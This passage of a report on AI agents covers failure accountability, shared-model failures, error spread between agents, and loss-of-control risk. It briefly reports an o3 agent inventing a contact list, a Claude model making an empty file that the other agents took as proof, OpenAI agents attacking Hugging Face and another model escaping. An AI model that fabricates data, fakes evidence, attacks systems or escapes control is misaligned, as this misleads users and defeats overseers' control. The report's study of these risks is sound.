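| Named manager | Reports of wrong refusals reached the manager, who did nothing |
| Clerk | The clerk had the payslips, enough time and the authority to disagree, but approved without looking |

Several of these could be true at once, so the logs should record what the clerk's screen showed and how long the clerk spent on the case, as well as the agent's input, instructions and model version. Records of workload and of earlier disagreements would show whether clerks could really say no. A written list of who may stop the agent, with the results of practice stops, would show whether anyone had the power to act on a warning.

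Saved versions matter because the agent's output varies. An investigator could rerun the application 100 times on the version that refused it. If the agent refused it 97 times, ordinary testing on similar cases should have revealed the problem, which suggests that the supplier or the bank is responsible. If the agent refused it three times, a tester who ran the case once would have had only about a 3 percent chance of seeing the error. The investigator would then do better to ask whether the bank had planned for rare mistakes, for example by offering a quick appeal.

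The evidence also has to last long enough to cover later complaints and claims. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, though banks may have to keep them longer under financial law. A customer in Britain can usually take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event. A person can bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive up to three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A deployer that deleted its logs after seven months could therefore meet the AI Act's minimum but leave nobody able to show what the clerk had seen.

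### Britain's proposal for an international agreement

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill.

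The proposal leaves "control" undefined. It could mean that a person approves each important action, that a person can stop the system, or that an identified organisation must answer for the result. The shop's refund agent, with its daily limit and stop control, would meet the second definition but not the first, because most refunds go out without approval. The bank's loan agent would meet the first, because a clerk confirmed the refusal, though without noticing the mistake. The compact's negotiators will also have to decide how quickly a person must be able to intervene, who checks that they can, and what happens to a country or company that breaks the agreement.

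## Could failures in ordinary services become catastrophic?

A wrongly refused loan or a deleted database mainly harms people who depend on one organisation. Failures like these could become catastrophic only if they hit many organisations together, reached services that people cannot do without, and lasted longer than staff could cope. The argument that this could happen has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

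- Many services depend on a few models, so their errors coincide. This has already happened.
- Agents pass errors to one another. Researchers have observed this in experiments and within single systems, but its spread between organisations is mostly a projection.
- Essential services depend on these systems. Some already use them, but an AI failure that cuts off power or water is a projection.
- People lose the ability to take over. There are early signs of fading skills, but a general inability to run services without AI is a projection.

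### Why coincidence matters

Suppose ten services each fail on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten services fail on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰. If one shared model causes every failure, the chance is 1 in 100. Each service fails equally often in both cases, so no organisation could tell the difference from its own records. Even if the shared model caused only a tenth of each service's failures, all ten would fail together on about one day in 1,000, or roughly once every three years.

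Simultaneous failures also remove the usual remedies. When one hospital's booking system fails, nearby hospitals can take some of its patients, but not if their systems have failed too.

For much of 10 June 2025, a fault at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT and the models that other companies build into their products. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites several large cloud outages as evidence that relying on a handful of companies is dangerous.

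A service can keep a second supplier's model ready for outages, but a backup model helps less with wrong answers. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On questions with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, so 60 percent is well above chance but less striking than it sounds. The figure also doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

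### What does non-determinism add?

Conventional software can also fail in many places at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, disrupting airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers still needed repairing by hand.

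That failure was deterministic, since the same file crashed each machine that loaded it. The danger comes from the shared weakness, and random variation between runs slightly reduces it by making errors less likely to coincide. Suppose ten services give the same difficult case to the same model. If the model gets it wrong in a random 10 percent of runs, the chance that all ten services get it wrong is 1 in 10 billion. If the model misreads the case every time, all ten get it wrong.

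Non-determinism does more harm by delaying the detection of faults. A computer crash is obvious, but Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation into the faults it had in 2025. Suppose ten services each handle 10,000 cases a day, and a fault in their shared model raises the error rate from 1 to 3 percent. The services would keep running, but they would make 42,000 extra mistakes in three weeks.

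A service that checks 20 cases a day would find about one error every five days before the fault and three every five days after it, too few for it to notice the change quickly. If the ten services pooled their results, they would see errors rise from about two a day to six, and would learn as much in one day as each could alone in ten. But Reid and colleagues find that data on agents' failures remains scarce, partly because organisations worry about their reputations.

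### How errors spread between agents

Services that share a model can fail together without contact between them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls this common-mode failure and distinguishes it from propagation, in which one failure helps cause another.

Reid and colleagues describe an error that spread between agents in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model asked to look up the list created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error spread even though the models came from different companies. The only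 harm was wasted time, but a false stock record or safety notice could spread in the same way.

How far an error spreads depends on how many agents receive it and how often they accept it. If each wrong message leads on average to R more, and R is below 1, one error produces a total of

1 / (1 − R)

wrong messages, including the original. Suppose each message reaches five agents. If each agent accepts the error and passes it on 10 percent of the time, R is 0.5 and the average total is two. At 18 percent, R is 0.9 and the total is ten. At 20 percent or more, the formula no longer gives a finite total, and the error can keep spreading until somebody stops it or it runs out of agents to reach. A small decline in checking can therefore matter a great deal. The formula assumes that agents accept errors independently, which agents built on the same model may not do.

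Few organisations are exposed to long chains of this kind yet. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues had not seen any organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions.

### Three levels of governance

Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three levels according to the rules the agents share. An organisation's control weakens as its agents deal with more of other parties' agents.

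At the simplest level, one organisation governs every agent. Suppose the online shop has one agent that handles refunds and another that orders stock. If wrong refund records lead the stock agent to order too few bottles, the shop can read both agents' logs, test the agents together and shut them both down.

At the next level, several organisations follow the same rules. The stock agent might buy from a supplier's agent in an online marketplace. The shop can still stop its own agent, but it cannot inspect the supplier's agent, and it cannot cancel an order alone once the supplier has acted on it. The marketplace could require shared logs and a cooling-off period if its members agree.

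Agents in a marketplace can also cause trouble even if none of them passes an error to another. If thousands of customers' agents all switch to the cheapest insurer at once, that insurer may raise its price, and the agents may all switch again. Automated trading contributed to a similar feedback loop in the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily erased roughly $1 trillion of American shares' value. Stock exchanges now pause trading when prices fall too fast, and a marketplace for agents could do the same.

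An open environment has no common authority. The shop enters such an environment as soon as a customer sends an AI agent to ask for a refund, even if the shop designed its own agent to deal with people. It may not know who is behind the customer's agent, or whether 100 agents belong to one person. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. If a fault spreads through public tools that many agents use, no single operator can halt it, and it is unclear whether an operator that ordered a general pause would have legal protection. The shop's daily refund limit would still cap its own losses, but not anyone else's.

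### Essential services and the people behind them

Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, has tested agents that automatically detect an outage and move critical network functions to working hardware. These examples show that essential services use AI, but not that they depend on it. For example, a grid operator that can switch back to its older software in ten minutes is in little danger from a failed model.

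Perhaps nobody knows how many operators could do that. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the American advocacy group ARI, points out that the United States has not designated the AI sector as critical infrastructure. The sector therefore lacks the information sharing and asset mapping that would help officials see which services rely on the same supplier. AI systems also depend on other services, because data centres need power, water and telecoms. A long power cut could disable AI systems that engineers need to restore the power, although backup generators reduce this risk.

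Staff may lose the skills to take over, and there may also be too few of them. Suppose a model fails for three days, and the retailer whose agents take 10,000 actions a day has kept 20 people who can do the work by hand. If each works six hours a day and spends five minutes per case, together they can handle 1,440 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 8,560 a day and reaches about 25,700. The retailer can clear late refunds over the following weeks, but an ambulance service cannot leave emergency calls waiting that long.

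The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that AI agents pose heightened risks because it is harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. It also finds that current techniques cannot make failures rare enough for many high-stakes settings.

They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and judge that current systems are not capable of this. Their evidence dates from before December 2025. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, and another OpenAI model has escaped. Neither case meets the definition, because people regained control, but both make the judgement less reassuring.

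### From disaster to permanent loss

Even a disaster that stopped several essential services might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "existential" for three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. In simplified notation, they write the chance of such an outcome as

p × (1 − Q) + r

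where p is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Q is the chance of avoiding a permanent outcome if one happens, and r is the chance of reaching a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe. Suppose p is 1 percent and Q is 99 percent. The chance of a catastrophe with a permanent outcome is then 1 in 10,000. Raising Q to 99.9 percent would cut it to 1 in 100,000, which is as much as preventing nine out of ten catastrophes would achieve.

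These values are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki give none. They insist that each step needs separate evidence. Proof that models share errors, for example, does not prove that a country would be unable to restore its power supply. Recovery also depends on more than surviving equipment and expertise. If communications fail, repair crews are harder to organise, and slow repairs prolong the communications failure.

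Ordinary services could contribute to a catastrophe without any outage or cascading failure. Organisations might hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for good reasons, until people had little influence. Reid and colleagues warn that competition could encourage this, because fully automated services may be faster and more efficient than those that keep a person in the loop. The loss of influence would be permanent only if people had no realistic way to take the decisions back.

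### The case for slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that AI spreads slowly when safety is at stake. If so, hospitals and power companies may have time to find faults and prepare alternatives before they depend on AI agents.

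Current practice gives this view some support. Hardly any firms in the Bank of England's survey let agents act with little human involvement. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get beyond trials because risk assessors refuse to approve behaviour they cannot characterise or guarantee.

But organisations can also become dependent on AI without carefully deciding to. Suppliers are adding agents to everyday office software, and consumers can use agents without anyone else's approval. A hospital might ban agents from its wards and still rely on a medicine supplier that uses one to manage stock. Attackers also use AI without waiting for risk assessments. Pendleton and colleagues believe that the time to add safeguards is limited, because changing these systems later will be difficult and very expensive.

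Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Bengio and colleagues also expect some safeguards to fail. They make no specific recommendations, but they list stronger critical infrastructure among the measures that would help society recover. The two groups therefore disagree more about how much time there is to prepare than about whether to do so.

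Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". This weakens the case that resilience is neglected, but a pledge alone does not ensure that a water company has staff who can run its pumps by hand.

### Which observations would favour each side?

| What to observe | Would suggest that failures can escalate | Would support Kapoor and colleagues |
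|---|---|---|
| Outages at model suppliers | Essential services stop together and their backups fail | Services slow down but continue |
| Errors passed between agents | An error crosses several organisations before anyone stops it | Checks at the first organisation stop it |
| Adoption in essential services | Operators quickly let agents act without approval or a fallback | Operators adopt agents slowly and keep alternatives |
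| Drills without AI | Staff cannot keep the service running | Staff cope, and recovery gets faster |

A few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 45 percent a year, there would be a 5 percent chance of five years without one. Drills can provide evidence sooner. A water company could disconnect its AI supplier for a day, with engineers standing by, and measure which functions its staff could keep running. If ten organisations that share a supplier did this on the same day, they would also learn whether they were all relying on the same emergency staff.
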